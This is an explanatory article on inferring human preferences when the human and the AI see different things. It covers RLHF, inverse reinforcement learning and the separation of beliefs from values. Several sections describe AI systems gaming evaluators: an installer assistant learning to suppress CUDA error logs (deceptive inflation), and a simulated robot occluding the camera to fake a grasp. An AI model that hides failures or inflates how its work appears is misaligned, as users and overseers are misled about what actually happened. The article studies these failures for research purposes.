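# Inferring human preferences when the human and the AI see different things

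## What preference inference assumes about who can see what

Preference inference means working out what a person wants from what they do, such as which route they drive, which answer they rate higher, or which setting they switch back. Machine learning researchers usually call it reward learning because it produces a reward function, a rule that scores each state or step and so gives an AI system a goal. Engineers turned to it because writing such a rule by hand often goes wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. The rule would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple rule that roughly captures the aim will often produce behaviour that scores well without doing what people want.

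Inferring what someone wants from a choice requires knowing what they knew at the time. A person who picks the worse of two options may want the worse result or may have missed a fact, and the choice looks the same in both cases. Most methods avoid this problem by assuming that the person and the learning system both see everything relevant to the choice.

### An installer, a user and a log

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) give a simple example in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. An AI assistant has to install the drivers for an Nvidia graphics card on a user's computer, and then CUDA, a toolkit that lets programs run calculations on that card. The drivers always install, but CUDA installs only with some probability p. After installing the drivers, the assistant can stop, run the ordinary CUDA command, or run it with a suffix that discards error messages. The ordinary command adds a line to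 the log whether it succeeds or fails. With the suffix, a failure adds no line. The user sees only the log.

The *state* is everything about the situation that matters to the outcome, whether or not anyone sees it. Here it is which software is on the machine and whether an attempt to install CUDA failed openly or silently. An *observation* is the part or trace of the state that a given party receives. The user's observation is the log. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions from the start of the task to its end. The reward function scores each state or step, and the *return* is the total over a trajectory. Lang and colleagues set the reward at 1 for installing the drivers, 10 for installing CUDA and −5 for a failed CUDA installation, with a further penalty r (zero or more) if the assistant suppressed the error. The trajectories that begin with installing the drivers then have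 these returns:

| What happens after the drivers install | What the log contains | Return |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA installs | Success lines for both | 11 |
| The assistant stops | Success line for the drivers | 1 |
| CUDA fails, error logged | Success line for the drivers, error line for CUDA | −4 |
| CUDA fails, error suppressed | Success line for the drivers | −4 − r |

The log is the same whether the assistant stopped early or failed silently. This is an example of *partial observability*, which means that the user's observations do not determine the state. The assistant sees the full state in this case. A *belief* is the set of probabilities a party assigns to the possible states or trajectories given what it observed. For example, a user who finds only the driver line might think it 80% likely that the assistant stopped there and 20% likely that it hid a failure. A *policy* is a rule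 for what an agent does given what it has observed, such as "install the drivers, then try CUDA with normal logging".

### Three settings for learning a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning takes behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning takes a reward function and searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. For example, a system might watch a skilled administrator set up a hundred machines and infer what the administrator cares about. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) identified the central difficulty, that many reward functions fit any given behaviour. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) points out that a function that awards zero to everything fits all behaviour equally well. The survey's formal definition of the problem stipulates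 that the demonstrated trajectories are "perfectly observed". The standard model behind it also assumes that the expert sees the full state, since the expert chooses actions based on the state itself.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses human judgments instead of the demonstrations used in inverse reinforcement learning. In Christiano and colleagues' version, a person watches two clips of the AI's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and marks the better one. A neural network called the reward model learns to assign scores that predict these choices. Meanwhile, the policy trains to score well on the reward model, and its new behaviour supplies more clips to compare. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison on average, and 700 comparisons brought simulated robots close to the performance they reached when training on the true reward. Developers now widely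 use RLHF and its variants to train language models such as ChatGPT.

In an assistance game, a human and an AI share a reward function that only the human knows at the start, so the AI has to learn it while helping. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) note in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* that teaching by the human and learning by the AI emerge from good play, without having to be programmed in, and that one can view RLHF as a way of solving such games. They also note that earlier analyses assumed that both players see the full state of the world.

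### How comparisons reveal returns

To get from choices to a reward function, a learner needs an account of how people choose. The usual one is Boltzmann-rational choice: people pick the better option more often, and the log-odds of their doing so are proportional to the difference in value. For two trajectories A and B with returns G(A) and G(B),

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(β × (G(A) − G(B))), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

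β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 they are equally likely to pick either option, and as β grows their chance of error approaches zero. For pairs, the formula is called the Bradley–Terry model, which Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, describes as the typical choice in RLHF. Researchers also apply the same exponential rule to demonstrations, as in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026).

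Suppose for now that the user sees everything and that β is 0.2. A full installation has a return of 11 and installing only the drivers has a return of 1, a difference of 10. Multiplying by 0.2 gives 2, and sigmoid(2) is about 0.88, so the user prefers the full installation about 88 times in 100. The return for installing only the drivers is 5 higher than for an openly failed CUDA installation, so the user prefers drivers only about 73 times in 100.

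The learner reverses this calculation. It records 88 choices against 12, takes the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.88/0.12) ≈ 2, and divides by 0.2 to get a difference in return of 10. From 73 choices against 27 it gets 5. These differences add up to 15, so it predicts that the user will prefer a full installation to an open failure about 95 times in 100, which it can check against the data. It cannot recover the absolute level of the returns, because returns of 111, 101 and 96 would produce the same choices as 11, 1 and −4. This doesn't affect which policy is best, since adding a constant to every return leaves the best policy unchanged. If β is unknown, the learner cannot recover the scale of the returns either, but that doesn't change the best policy.

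Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved the general result in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. It concerns *identifiability*, which is whether unlimited data of a given kind would determine the quantity sought. Boltzmann-rational comparisons between all the complete trajectories that can occur determine the return function up to an additive constant, but they do not quite determine the reward function underneath it. For example, suppose the assistant gets 3 extra points on reaching the state "drivers installed" and loses 3 points when it leaves that state. The step-by-step rewards change, but the total for every complete trajectory stays the same, so no comparison of complete trajectories could reveal the difference. The difference would not matter for this task either, since the best policy depends on the totals.

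The result depends on the person making mistakes, because the frequency of a Boltzmann-rational person's errors shows how large the differences in return are. Someone who always chose the better trajectory would reveal only an order: full installation first, drivers only second, open failure third. That order isn't enough to choose an action when outcomes are uncertain. Trying CUDA with normal logging has an expected return of 11p − 4(1 − p), against 1 for stopping after the drivers, so the attempt is worthwhile whenever the success rate p exceeds one third. Returns of 2, 1 and −100 give the same order, but the attempt would then need a success rate above 99%.

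This depends heavily on the exact form of the errors, as Skalse and colleagues stress. Christiano and colleagues modified the plain formula by assuming a 10% chance that the person responds at random, reasoning that human raters make mistakes at some constant rate however obvious the answer. Such a person would prefer the full installation to the open failure about 91 times in 100. A learner that ignored the random responses would estimate the difference between the two at 11.4 instead of 15. The theorem is therefore best read as an upper limit on what a learner can infer from comparisons, given unlimited data and the right model of the person.

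### When the two sides see different things

The G in the formula is the return of the trajectory that took place. The inversion works only if the person judges that trajectory and the learner knows which trajectory the person judged. Suppose the user sees only logs, and compares one that contains a CUDA error with one that contains just the driver line. The second log came from a suppressed failure, so its true return is no higher than the first's, and is lower if there is any penalty for hiding the error. A user who thinks the assistant probably stopped early will still usually prefer the second log. The learner, inverting the formula as before, then assigns the suppressed failure the higher return, and more comparisons only increase its confidence in that wrong estimate.

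A mismatch of this kind can arise in several ways.

| Gap | In the installer case | What the learner may wrongly infer |
|---|---|---|
| The human misses part of the state or of the AI's conduct | The assistant suppressed the error, so the log has no trace of it | The user likes suppressed failures |
| The human could see it but overlooks it | The error is on line 3,000 of a log that the user skims | The user does not mind the error |
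| The AI misses what the human sees or does | The new drivers break the user's other screen, which the assistant cannot detect, and the user removes them | The user does not want working drivers |
| Each side knows something the other does not | The assistant knows which versions conflict; the user knows which programs will run next week | A choice made without the assistant's knowledge reflects a settled preference |

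Lang and colleagues study the first gap, with an assistant that sees the full state and a user who does not. In the second gap, the information is on the screen, but the user has too little attention to take it all in. Xing distinguishes comparisons that are "hard because close", where the two options are about equally good, from those that are "hard because hidden", where the options differ a great deal but the difference takes effort to find. Both can produce a split near 50–50, which under the standard formula implies a small difference in return.

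The third gap has a longer history in robotics. *Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise* (2021) considers a robot that learns to sort onions by watching a person whose work is partly blocked from view, and calls the usual assumption of full and perfect observation particularly impractical for robots. Much more is hidden from a conversational AI. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, point out that it receives text and clicks, while the state that matters includes the user's goals, beliefs and mood. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), a survey, already treated a learner with a partial view separately from a demonstrator with a partial view. Emmons and colleagues study the last row of the table, in which both parties hold private information and either one's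 actions can change what the other sees.

The first gap appeared early in the history of RLHF. OpenAI's post *Learning from human preferences* (June 2017), which announced joint work with DeepMind by Christiano and colleagues, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects. Human evaluators compared video clips of its attempts and marked the one that came closer to the goal. The robot ended up placing its hand between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to grasp the object on video but held nothing.

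The state included the distance between the hand and the object, but the evaluators observed only a flat picture that gave them little sense of depth. A hand in front of the object looked much like a hand around it. Evaluators who mistook one for the other would reward the failed grasp, the reward model would learn to score it highly, and the policy would produce more of it. This could happen without any intent on the robot's part, although OpenAI wrote of policies that "trick the evaluators". Moving the hand between the camera and the object was one way to produce clips that people preferred, and it was presumably easier than grasping the object.

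To fix this, OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene so that the evaluators could judge depth, and left the learning algorithm unchanged. OpenAI reported that this solved the particular problem, but the fix depended on somebody noticing that the grasp was false and knowing which visual cue was missing.

In the same project, Christiano and colleagues used simulated walking and running tasks whose standard versions penalise large torques, the turning forces at a robot's joints. They removed the penalty because a person watching a video cannot see torque. That was reasonable for a benchmark, where the experimenters decide what counts as success. But a user whose CUDA installation has silently failed cannot drop the hidden part of the task, because a working installation is what they wanted.

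## How a person's beliefs can be mistaken for their values

The user who preferred the clean log misjudged what the assistant had done. A similar problem arises when an AI watches a person's own decisions, because people's choices depend on what they expect as well as what they want.

Suppose a woman has to decide whether to back up her computer before a system upgrade. Skipping the backup saves her 2 units of effort. If the upgrade fails and she has no backup, she loses data worth v to her. Let q be the probability she assigns to a failure. The value of skipping, compared with backing up, is then

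2 − q × v

If she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, this number is also the log-odds that she skips. She believes failure has a probability of 0.1 and values her data at 10, so the log-odds are 2 − 0.1 × 10 = 1. She would skip about 73 times in 100.

An AI assistant has access to other users' crash reports and knows that the true probability of a crash is 0.5. It assumes that she knows this too. It infers the log-odds of 1 from her choices, solves 2 − 0.5 × v = 1, and concludes that her data is worth 2 to her. It then recommends skipping the backup, because it calculates the value of skipping as 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 1. Her data is actually worth 10 to her, so the value of skipping is 2 − 0.5 × 10 = −3.

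The AI's arithmetic is correct. Her choices depend on the value v weighted by her belief q, so the AI can infer from them only that q × v = 1. Many pairs of belief and value have that product.

| Her belief that the upgrade will fail | What her data must be worth | Value of skipping if the true probability is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 | −8 |
| 0.1 | 10 | −3 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | +1 |
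| 1 | 1 | +1.5 |

Watching her make the same choice a thousand more times would not show which row is true, and neither would changing the effort. If a new tool cut the effort of a backup from 2 to 1, the log-odds would fall from 1 to 0 whichever row was true. She would also make the same choices if she had seen a warning about the upgrade but paid no attention to it.

As long as her beliefs stay the same, every row predicts her behaviour equally well, so a system that only has to predict whether she will skip can use any of them. The choice of row matters when the AI acts on information she lacks or gives her that information. If she learned that the true probability was 0.5, the AI would predict that she would go on skipping 73 times in 100, but she would skip about 5 times in 100.

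Economists have the same reason to care about the distinction, since they often infer preferences to forecast what people will do under an untried policy. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily. The tax has varied so little that past reactions give almost no evidence of how buyers would respond to a large cut, so economists estimated what car buyers want and simulated the cut. Any mistake about what the buyers expected when they bought carries over into such a forecast.

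### Inferring beliefs and desires together

People routinely infer a person's beliefs and values together. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) describes Harold, who walks to the campus library on a Sunday and finds it locked. He probably wanted a book and wrongly thought the library was open. Or he may have been nearly sure it was closed but needed the book so badly that he went anyway. If he is carrying a book due back tomorrow, he may have come to use the night drop box.

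Their method treats this as inverse planning. For every combination of belief and desire on a grid, it computes how a sensible planner would probably act, then gives more weight to the combinations that make the observed actions likely. They tested it on animations of a hungry student looking for lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks visit the campus, but there are only two parking spots, and a building hides one of them from the student's office. In one animation, the student walks past the Korean truck, looks round the corner, sees the Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one. Viewers conclude that the student wanted Mexican food most and expected to find it behind the building, although the Mexican truck never appears.

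The inference is possible because the animation shows more than which truck the student chooses. The layout of the buildings determines what the student can see from each position, and each step takes effort. The student also acts both before and after seeing the hidden spot, and wants the same things throughout. The student walks past the Korean truck, which shows that they hoped for something better, and then turns back, which shows that they were not hoping for the Lebanese truck.

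Sixteen participants rated the student's desires and initial beliefs. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) compared such ratings with the full model and three simpler ones across 73 scenarios. The numbers are correlations with the average human judgment, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Model | What it leaves out | Desires | Beliefs |
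|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | – | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| TrueBelief | False beliefs: the student knows where every truck is | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| NoCost | The effort of walking | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| MotionHeuristic | All planning: it uses only cues such as movement towards a truck | 0.62 | 0.77 |

TrueBelief makes the same assumption as the AI in the backup example. It matches the belief ratings badly, as expected, but it also matches the desire ratings less well than the full model does. The motion cues match the belief ratings about as well as the full model, but only with ten weights fitted to the ratings. They match the desire ratings worst of all.

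In a second experiment, participants could not see the food carts and had to work out the carts' locations from the path of someone who could. The full model's correlation with their answers was 0.91, compared with 0.63 for TrueBelief. So an observer with a good model of another person's view can also use that person's behaviour as evidence about the world.

These experiments show how people interpret others, but they could not check whether the participants or the model were right, because the student was an animation with no real beliefs. The designs also favoured the method. The researchers set aside five further scenarios in the 2017 analysis because no combination of belief and desire made the path sensible, and real behaviour often includes such paths. Even under these conditions, beliefs were harder to infer than desires. Baker and colleagues noted in 2011 that reaching for a glass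 shows that someone wants a drink, but no movement shows as directly what she thinks is in it.

Later work often simplifies one side of the problem. *MMToM-QA* (2024), a test for AI models, shows people searching for things at home. Someone who opens a cupboard may wrongly think the wine is inside, or may be looking for something else. Each question gives either the person's goal or their belief and asks about the other. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) starts from a joint formula for goals and beliefs but assumes the agent knows the true state, so only the goal and the state are left to infer.

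*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) adds temptation as another explanation for a person's choices. Its simulated agents walk across a grid to a doughnut shop, a vegetarian café or a noodle shop. They may be wrong about which places are open. They may also discount later rewards hyperbolically, dividing the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + kd, where k sets how steeply they discount. An agent that planned to eat at the café may then choose a doughnut when it passes close to the doughnut shop. Some agents foresee this and take a detour to avoid the shop.

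In one episode, the agent takes a long route to the café while the noodle shop is closed. The agent may have been avoiding the doughnuts, or may have wanted noodles and not known that the shop was closed. The path implies a strong liking for noodles if the agent was confident that the shop was open, but gives no evidence about noodles if the agent knew it was closed. The method reports a probability for each explanation, which reflects the uncertainty better than picking one, but the probabilities depend partly on its starting assumptions.

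When the researchers asked people to explain such paths without telling them what the agent knew, people gave false beliefs and simple preferences as explanations more often than temptation. The method produced the same three leading explanations. In another experiment, 50 people saw an agent choose doughnuts twice and the café once, and 54% inferred that the agent really preferred the café. The method gave this a probability of 59%. The match is weak evidence because the margin of error on the 54% was 7 points either way, a range that includes an even split.

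### Learning the beliefs first

If an AI already knows what someone is trying to do, it can use their mistakes to learn what they believe. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) applies this to beliefs about dynamics, meaning how actions change the state. The algorithm searches for the dynamics under which a person's actions in tasks with known rewards would have been close to optimal. It then treats these dynamics as the person's beliefs when interpreting their behaviour in tasks where the reward is unknown.

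One task with a known goal is not enough to infer what a person believes their controls do. If someone is trying to reach a particular square on a grid, an algorithm could explain any movement by supposing that they thought every button led to that square. Observing several tasks rules out such explanations, because the same belief has to explain the person's behaviour when the target is somewhere else. In simulations on a 7 × 7 grid, with simulated users who were wrong about what their buttons did, estimates of their beliefs became more accurate as the number of tasks grew.

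The researchers then tried to infer the simulated users' rewards. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning failed when it assumed that the users knew the real dynamics, but succeeded when it used the beliefs that their algorithm had learned. Estimating rewards and dynamics at the same time worked better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first. Reddy and colleagues note that their algorithm could in principle work without known rewards, but that the correct beliefs were then usually too difficult to learn.

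They also tested 12 people on Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players crashed often, and their actions made more sense for a slower version of the game. The researchers added software that inferred from each key press what the player expected to happen, then chose the action that would produce that result in the real game. Players then landed more often and crashed less. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that their intended actions were carried out rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

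This is good evidence that the software helped, but weaker evidence that it had found the players' beliefs, since nobody knows what those beliefs were. The assistance also cut the craft's average speed by 30%, which might make landing easier for anyone. A player could understand the physics but be too slow to use that knowledge, and Reddy and colleagues point out that people may plan with a simplified model even when they know the real one.

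Mistaken beliefs of this kind can account for a large share of errors. In *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control*, Golub, Yu and Chase (2015) studied rhesus monkeys that used a brain–machine interface, which turns neural activity into movement. A mismatch between the monkeys' internal models of the interface and the interface itself explained roughly 65% of their movement errors. A learner that treated those errors as random noise, as the standard formula does, would have missed the cause of most of them.

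*Inverse rational control* estimates an agent's reward and internal model together when the agent sees only part of the state. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (Kwon, Schrater and colleagues, 2020) uses a task in which a firefly blinks briefly and the agent has to steer to where it was. The agent has no landmarks and must estimate its position from the apparent motion of the ground. The experimenter sees the agent's true position and actions but not its noisy observations or beliefs.

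The method first trains a neural network to perform the task well under many combinations of rewards, dynamics and sensory noise. It then searches for the combination that best explains the observed actions. Since the agent's observations are private, each round of the search samples 50 sequences of them, calculates how likely the actions would be given each sequence, and adjusts the estimates. With 500 trajectories, the estimates closely matched the true settings of simulated agents.

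Those simulated agents came from the family of models that the method searched, and they planned rationally given their beliefs. The result shows that behaviour can be enough to tell beliefs from values when the family is right and small enough, but not how often a real person belongs to such a family. *Rational thoughts in neural codes* (2020) combines the method with neural data, and Pitkow illustrated the combination with an artificial neural network trained to forage.

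### What behaviour alone cannot settle

All of these methods assume that people plan fairly sensibly given their beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split behaviour into a reward function and a *planner*, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of a person's rationality, biases and false beliefs. They then suppose that the AI knows the person's policy perfectly, so it could learn nothing more by observing them.

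Even then, every possible reward function fits the policy when combined with some planner. The proof takes one line, because a planner can simply ignore the reward and always output the observed policy. For someone who always skips her backups, the following explanations all work:

- She wants nothing, and her planner outputs "skip" whatever the reward is.
- Her reward is 1 for whatever she actually does, and she maximises it.
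- Her reward is −1 for whatever she actually does, and she always chooses the worst option.

Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't rule these out, even if they seem contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the policy, and the three above contain little more than that, so they are among the simplest available. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward also adds almost nothing to the program's length. We therefore can't use simplicity to tell a woman who values her data from one who wants to lose it and always does what she likes least.

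The weaker part of this argument is the claim that a realistic explanation would be more complex than the degenerate ones. This is a conjecture, which the paper supports by pointing to how much detail a full account of human biases would need and how much people disagree about what counts as rational. The results about the degenerate explanations are theorems, given a programming language in which a few basic operations are short.

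The result also doesn't make preference inference hopeless, and Armstrong and Mindermann don't claim that it does. People often agree about what others want and where others have gone wrong, which suggests that they share assumptions they did not learn from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*. Even a fairly modest one narrows the possibilities in the backup example. If the woman prefers less effort and chooses by expected value, then q × v = 1, and since q cannot exceed 1, her data must be worth at least 1 to her. This rules out the possibility that she wants to lose her data. But every row of the table remains possible, and whether she should make the backup depends on the row.

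Decision theorists encountered this remaining problem long before machine learning researchers. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage showed that someone whose choices satisfy certain axioms acts as if they were maximising expected utility under a single set of probabilities. But the probabilities are unique only if each outcome has the same utility in every state of the world. If utility can depend on the state, one can double a state's probability, halve all the utilities in it, and make matching adjustments in the other states. Every product of probability and utility stays the same, so the person's choices do too.

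This makes it harder to measure beliefs with bets. Suppose the AI offers the woman a choice between a small sum if the upgrade fails and a lottery ticket for the same sum with known odds. If money is equally useful to her whether or not the upgrade fails, she will be indifferent when the ticket has a 10% chance of winning. But after a failed upgrade she might have to pay for repairs, and money might then be worth twice as much to her, which would make her indifferent at about 18%. An AI that took 18% as her belief would value her data at 5.5 instead of 10.

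In 1983, the economists Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind proposed separating people's beliefs from their values by adding hypothetical choices under stated probabilities to their real choices. The AI could ask a person what she would do if she knew that half of all upgrades failed. This method works if her hypothetical choices reflect the same values as her real ones, which her real choices alone cannot confirm.

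### Which extra assumptions help

Suppose she reads and believes a report that puts the failure rate for one upgrade at 0.3, and the AI knows this. The log-odds that she skips are now 2 − 0.3 × 10 = −1. Knowing her belief for this one choice is enough for the AI to work out that her data is worth 10, and then to infer from her earlier choices that she had believed the probability was 0.1. Knowing only what she observed is a weaker condition, because a report that appeared on her screen may not have changed her mind.

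A known reward works in the same way. Suppose another folder holds files that she could replace for 30. The log-odds of her skipping its backup are 2 − 0.1 × 30 = −1. An observer can use this to infer her belief and then the value of her own data, provided the belief is the same in both cases. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes a more general version, in which a system learns how behaviour maps to rewards from tasks whose rewards are known. This avoids needing an explicit model of human planning, but it relies on people behaving in new tasks as they did in those examples.

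Even when several tasks share one unknown reward, the AI needs to know at least one of the person's beliefs to infer that reward. Suppose the same data is on two computers, and the woman skips backups with log-odds of 1 on the old one and 1.5 on the new one. The products of belief and value are then 1 and 0.5. The AI learns that she considers the new computer half as risky as the old one, but not how risky she considers either. Observing her on more computers doesn't solve this, because each one adds an unknown belief along with an observation.

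The AI could also ask her what probability she assigns. If she says 10%, the AI gets the right value. If she says 5% but acts on 10%, the AI will value her data at 20. Zolnouri and Cayci analyse how this kind of error spreads in a more general setting, where the reward is a weighted sum of features and the learner averages those features over a belief. A wrong model of the dynamics distorts the belief, which distorts the averaged features and then the learned weights. In the backup example, though, the AI can give the right advice even if her stated belief is quite inaccurate. With a true probability of 0.5, she should make the backup whenever her data is worth more than 4, so any stated belief below 25% leads to the right recommendation.

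If she updates her beliefs rationally, an AI can separate her belief from her values even if it isn't told her starting belief. Suppose a new tool displays a warning three times as often before upgrades that fail as before upgrades that succeed, and she knows this. By Bayes' rule, a warning raises her belief that the upgrade will fail from q to 3q / (1 + 2q), which takes 0.1 to 0.25. Her log-odds of skipping fall from 1 to −0.5, so the product of belief and value rises from 1 to 2.5. A warning would multiply her belief by 2.5 only if that belief started at 0.1, so she must value her data at 10. Inference in the food-truck model uses the moment when the student looks round the corner in the same way.

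The method is sensitive to how people update their beliefs. If she underreacts and treats the warning as only twice as likely before a failure as otherwise, her belief rises to about 0.18 and the product to 1.82. An AI that still assumed perfect updating would conclude that she had started with a belief of 0.325 and that her data was worth about 3.1. It would then repeat the original mistake of recommending that she skip the backup, because of a fairly ordinary error in her reasoning.

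*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) notes that even with the right model of the person, a whole set of rewards fits the person's behaviour. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes this set for Boltzmann-style behaviour, which is the same under a reward r(s, a) as under r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s′)]. Here Φ can assign any number to each state, γ is the discount on future reward, and the expectation is over the next state s′. The added terms are a general form of the 3 points that the installer gained and then lost.

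This difference between reward functions is harmless when the human and the AI share beliefs, but its expected value depends on the probabilities of the next state. One reward function for the backup user gives 2 for the effort saved by skipping a backup and −10 for losing the data. Another gives 1 for skipping and nothing for anything else. She believes the probability of loss is 0.1, so without discounting, both make skipping worth 1 and lead to the same choices. At the true probability of 0.5, skipping is worth −3 under the first and +1 under the second.

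*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) assumes that an agent's model of the world can be only partly identified from its behaviour, and examines which actions remain possible given that uncertainty. An assistant could handle the backup decision similarly. It could keep every row of the table, notice that the rows lead to different choices about the backup, and ask her whether she thinks the chance of failure is above or below one in four.

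## What training on feedback learns when the evaluator sees only part

Standard RLHF treats comparisons as judgments of what happened and does not model what the evaluator believed. Lang and colleagues worked out what it learns when the evaluator sees only part of what happened and everything else goes well. In a forum post about their paper, they list the assumptions they keep: a single evaluator with a fixed reward function, who makes Boltzmann-rational choices and is competent to judge whatever she sees. They also assume unlimited comparisons.

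Take the installer again, with a penalty r of 1 for hiding an error, so that a suppressed failure has a return of −5. A user who finds only the driver line and gives a hidden failure a 20% chance, as before, expects a return of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−5) = −0.2. A log with a CUDA error can only mean an open failure, which is worth −4. She compares the two logs by these expected returns:

P(log A preferred to log B) = sigmoid(β × (expected return given A − expected return given B))

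The driver-only log looks better by 3.8. With β at 0.2, she prefers it about 68 times in 100.

The learner recovers the difference of 3.8 but assumes that the evaluator saw the trajectories. If the driver-only log came from a suppressed failure, the learner scores that failure 3.8 above an open one, although the suppressed failure is actually worth 1 less.

Suppose observations are *deterministic*, meaning that a given trajectory always produces the same log. Repeating the calculation for every pair then gives each trajectory a score equal to the return the user expects after seeing its log, up to an additive constant. Lang and colleagues call this score G_obs. It measures how good a trajectory looks to the user, which can differ from its true return G.

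| What happens after the drivers install | True return G | G_obs | The user's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installs | 11 | 11 | None |
| The assistant stops | 1 | −0.2 | Too low by 1.2 |
| CUDA fails, error logged | −4 | −4 | None |
| CUDA fails, error suppressed | −5 | −0.2 | Too high by 4.8 |

The true value of a policy, J, is the average of G over the trajectories the policy produces. Its apparent value, J_obs, is the average of G_obs over the same trajectories. RLHF trains the policy on the learned scores, so it optimizes for J_obs. The policy with the highest J_obs makes the user likely to believe that good outcomes occurred, but it may not make those outcomes as likely as the policy with the highest J would.

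### Two ways to look better

The last column of the table contains two kinds of error. The *overestimation error* of a trajectory is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, or zero if it does not. The *underestimation error* is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs, or zero if it does not. Averaging each error over the trajectories that a policy produces gives an exact relation:

J_obs − J = average overestimation − average underestimation

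Lang and colleagues use these averages to define two failures. Both definitions compare a policy with a reference policy, which is truly optimal in their theorem.

- *Deceptive inflation*: the policy has a higher average overestimation than the reference policy, and a higher J_obs.
- *Overjustification*: the policy has a lower average underestimation than the reference policy, and a lower J.

Scott Emmons, one of the paper's authors, illustrated deceptive inflation and overjustification in the podcast interview *33 – RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* (Filan, 2024), using the example of a child told to clean the house. In deceptive inflation, the child sweeps the dirt under the couch, which makes the house look cleaner than it is. In overjustification, the child carries the broom through the living room on every trip so that the parents can see the child working. The detour wastes time and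 interrupts the parents' television, but it corrects their suspicion that the child is doing nothing.

The theorem compares a policy that is optimal for J but not for J_obs with one that is optimal for J_obs but not for J. If observations are deterministic, the policy that RLHF selects must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the truly optimal one.

The proof starts from the fact that the RLHF policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the optimal policy, so its gap J_obs − J is larger. That gap equals average overestimation minus average underestimation, so the RLHF policy must have higher overestimation, lower underestimation, or both. If its overestimation is higher, it meets the definition of deceptive inflation, because its J_obs is also higher. If its underestimation is lower, it meets the definition of overjustification, because its J is also lower.

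Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) restate this as a bound in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*. Compared with the optimal policy, the RLHF policy must gain at least as much from the evaluator's errors as it loses in true return. A policy whose true return is 10 points lower can be selected only if the errors favour it by at least 10 points. An evaluator with small errors therefore can't prefer a policy that is much worse than the optimal one.

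The condition that the optimal policy is not also optimal for J_obs matters only for ties. If a worse policy looks exactly as good as the best one, RLHF may pick the worse one, which need not meet either definition.

### Hidden errors and unwanted logs

In the CUDA example, the outcome depends on the user's suspicion h, the probability she gives to a hidden failure when she sees only the driver line. Suppose h is 0.2, the penalty r is 1, and CUDA installs successfully half the time. The assistant has three sensible options after installing the drivers.

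| Policy | J | J_obs | Average overestimation | Average underestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −0.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Try CUDA with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Try CUDA with errors suppressed | 3 | 5.4 | 2.4 | 0 |

Normal logging is best for the user, but RLHF selects suppression, an example of deceptive inflation. Suppression is actually worse by 0.5, but the user's errors shift the comparison by 2.4 in its favor, so it looks better by 1.9.

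How suspicious would she have to be to prevent it? An open failure always looks like −4, and a hidden one looks like 1 − h(5 + r). Hiding therefore looks better whenever

h < 5 / (5 + r)

When r is 1, the threshold is about 83%, so a user who thought that 80% of driver-only logs hid a failure would still teach the assistant to hide failures. Her suspicion lowers the score of a hidden failure, but an open failure scores even lower because she is certain it happened, and she minds the failure much more than the hiding. If she minded the hiding far more, with r at 45, a suspicion above 10% would be enough to keep her from teaching the assistant to hide failures.

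Above the threshold, RLHF chooses normal logging, which is the right policy as long as CUDA has a better than one in three chance of installing. When the chance is lower, the assistant should stop after the drivers. Suppose it is one in ten:

| Policy | J | J_obs if h = 0.2 | J_obs if h = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −0.2 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA with normal logging | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA with errors suppressed | −3.4 | 0.9 | −2.9 |

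With the trusting user, the assistant again learns to hide failures. With the suspicious user, it learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail, because she prefers a visible failure to silence, which she interprets as a cover-up. This behavior is called overjustification, and it leaves her 3.5 points worse off.

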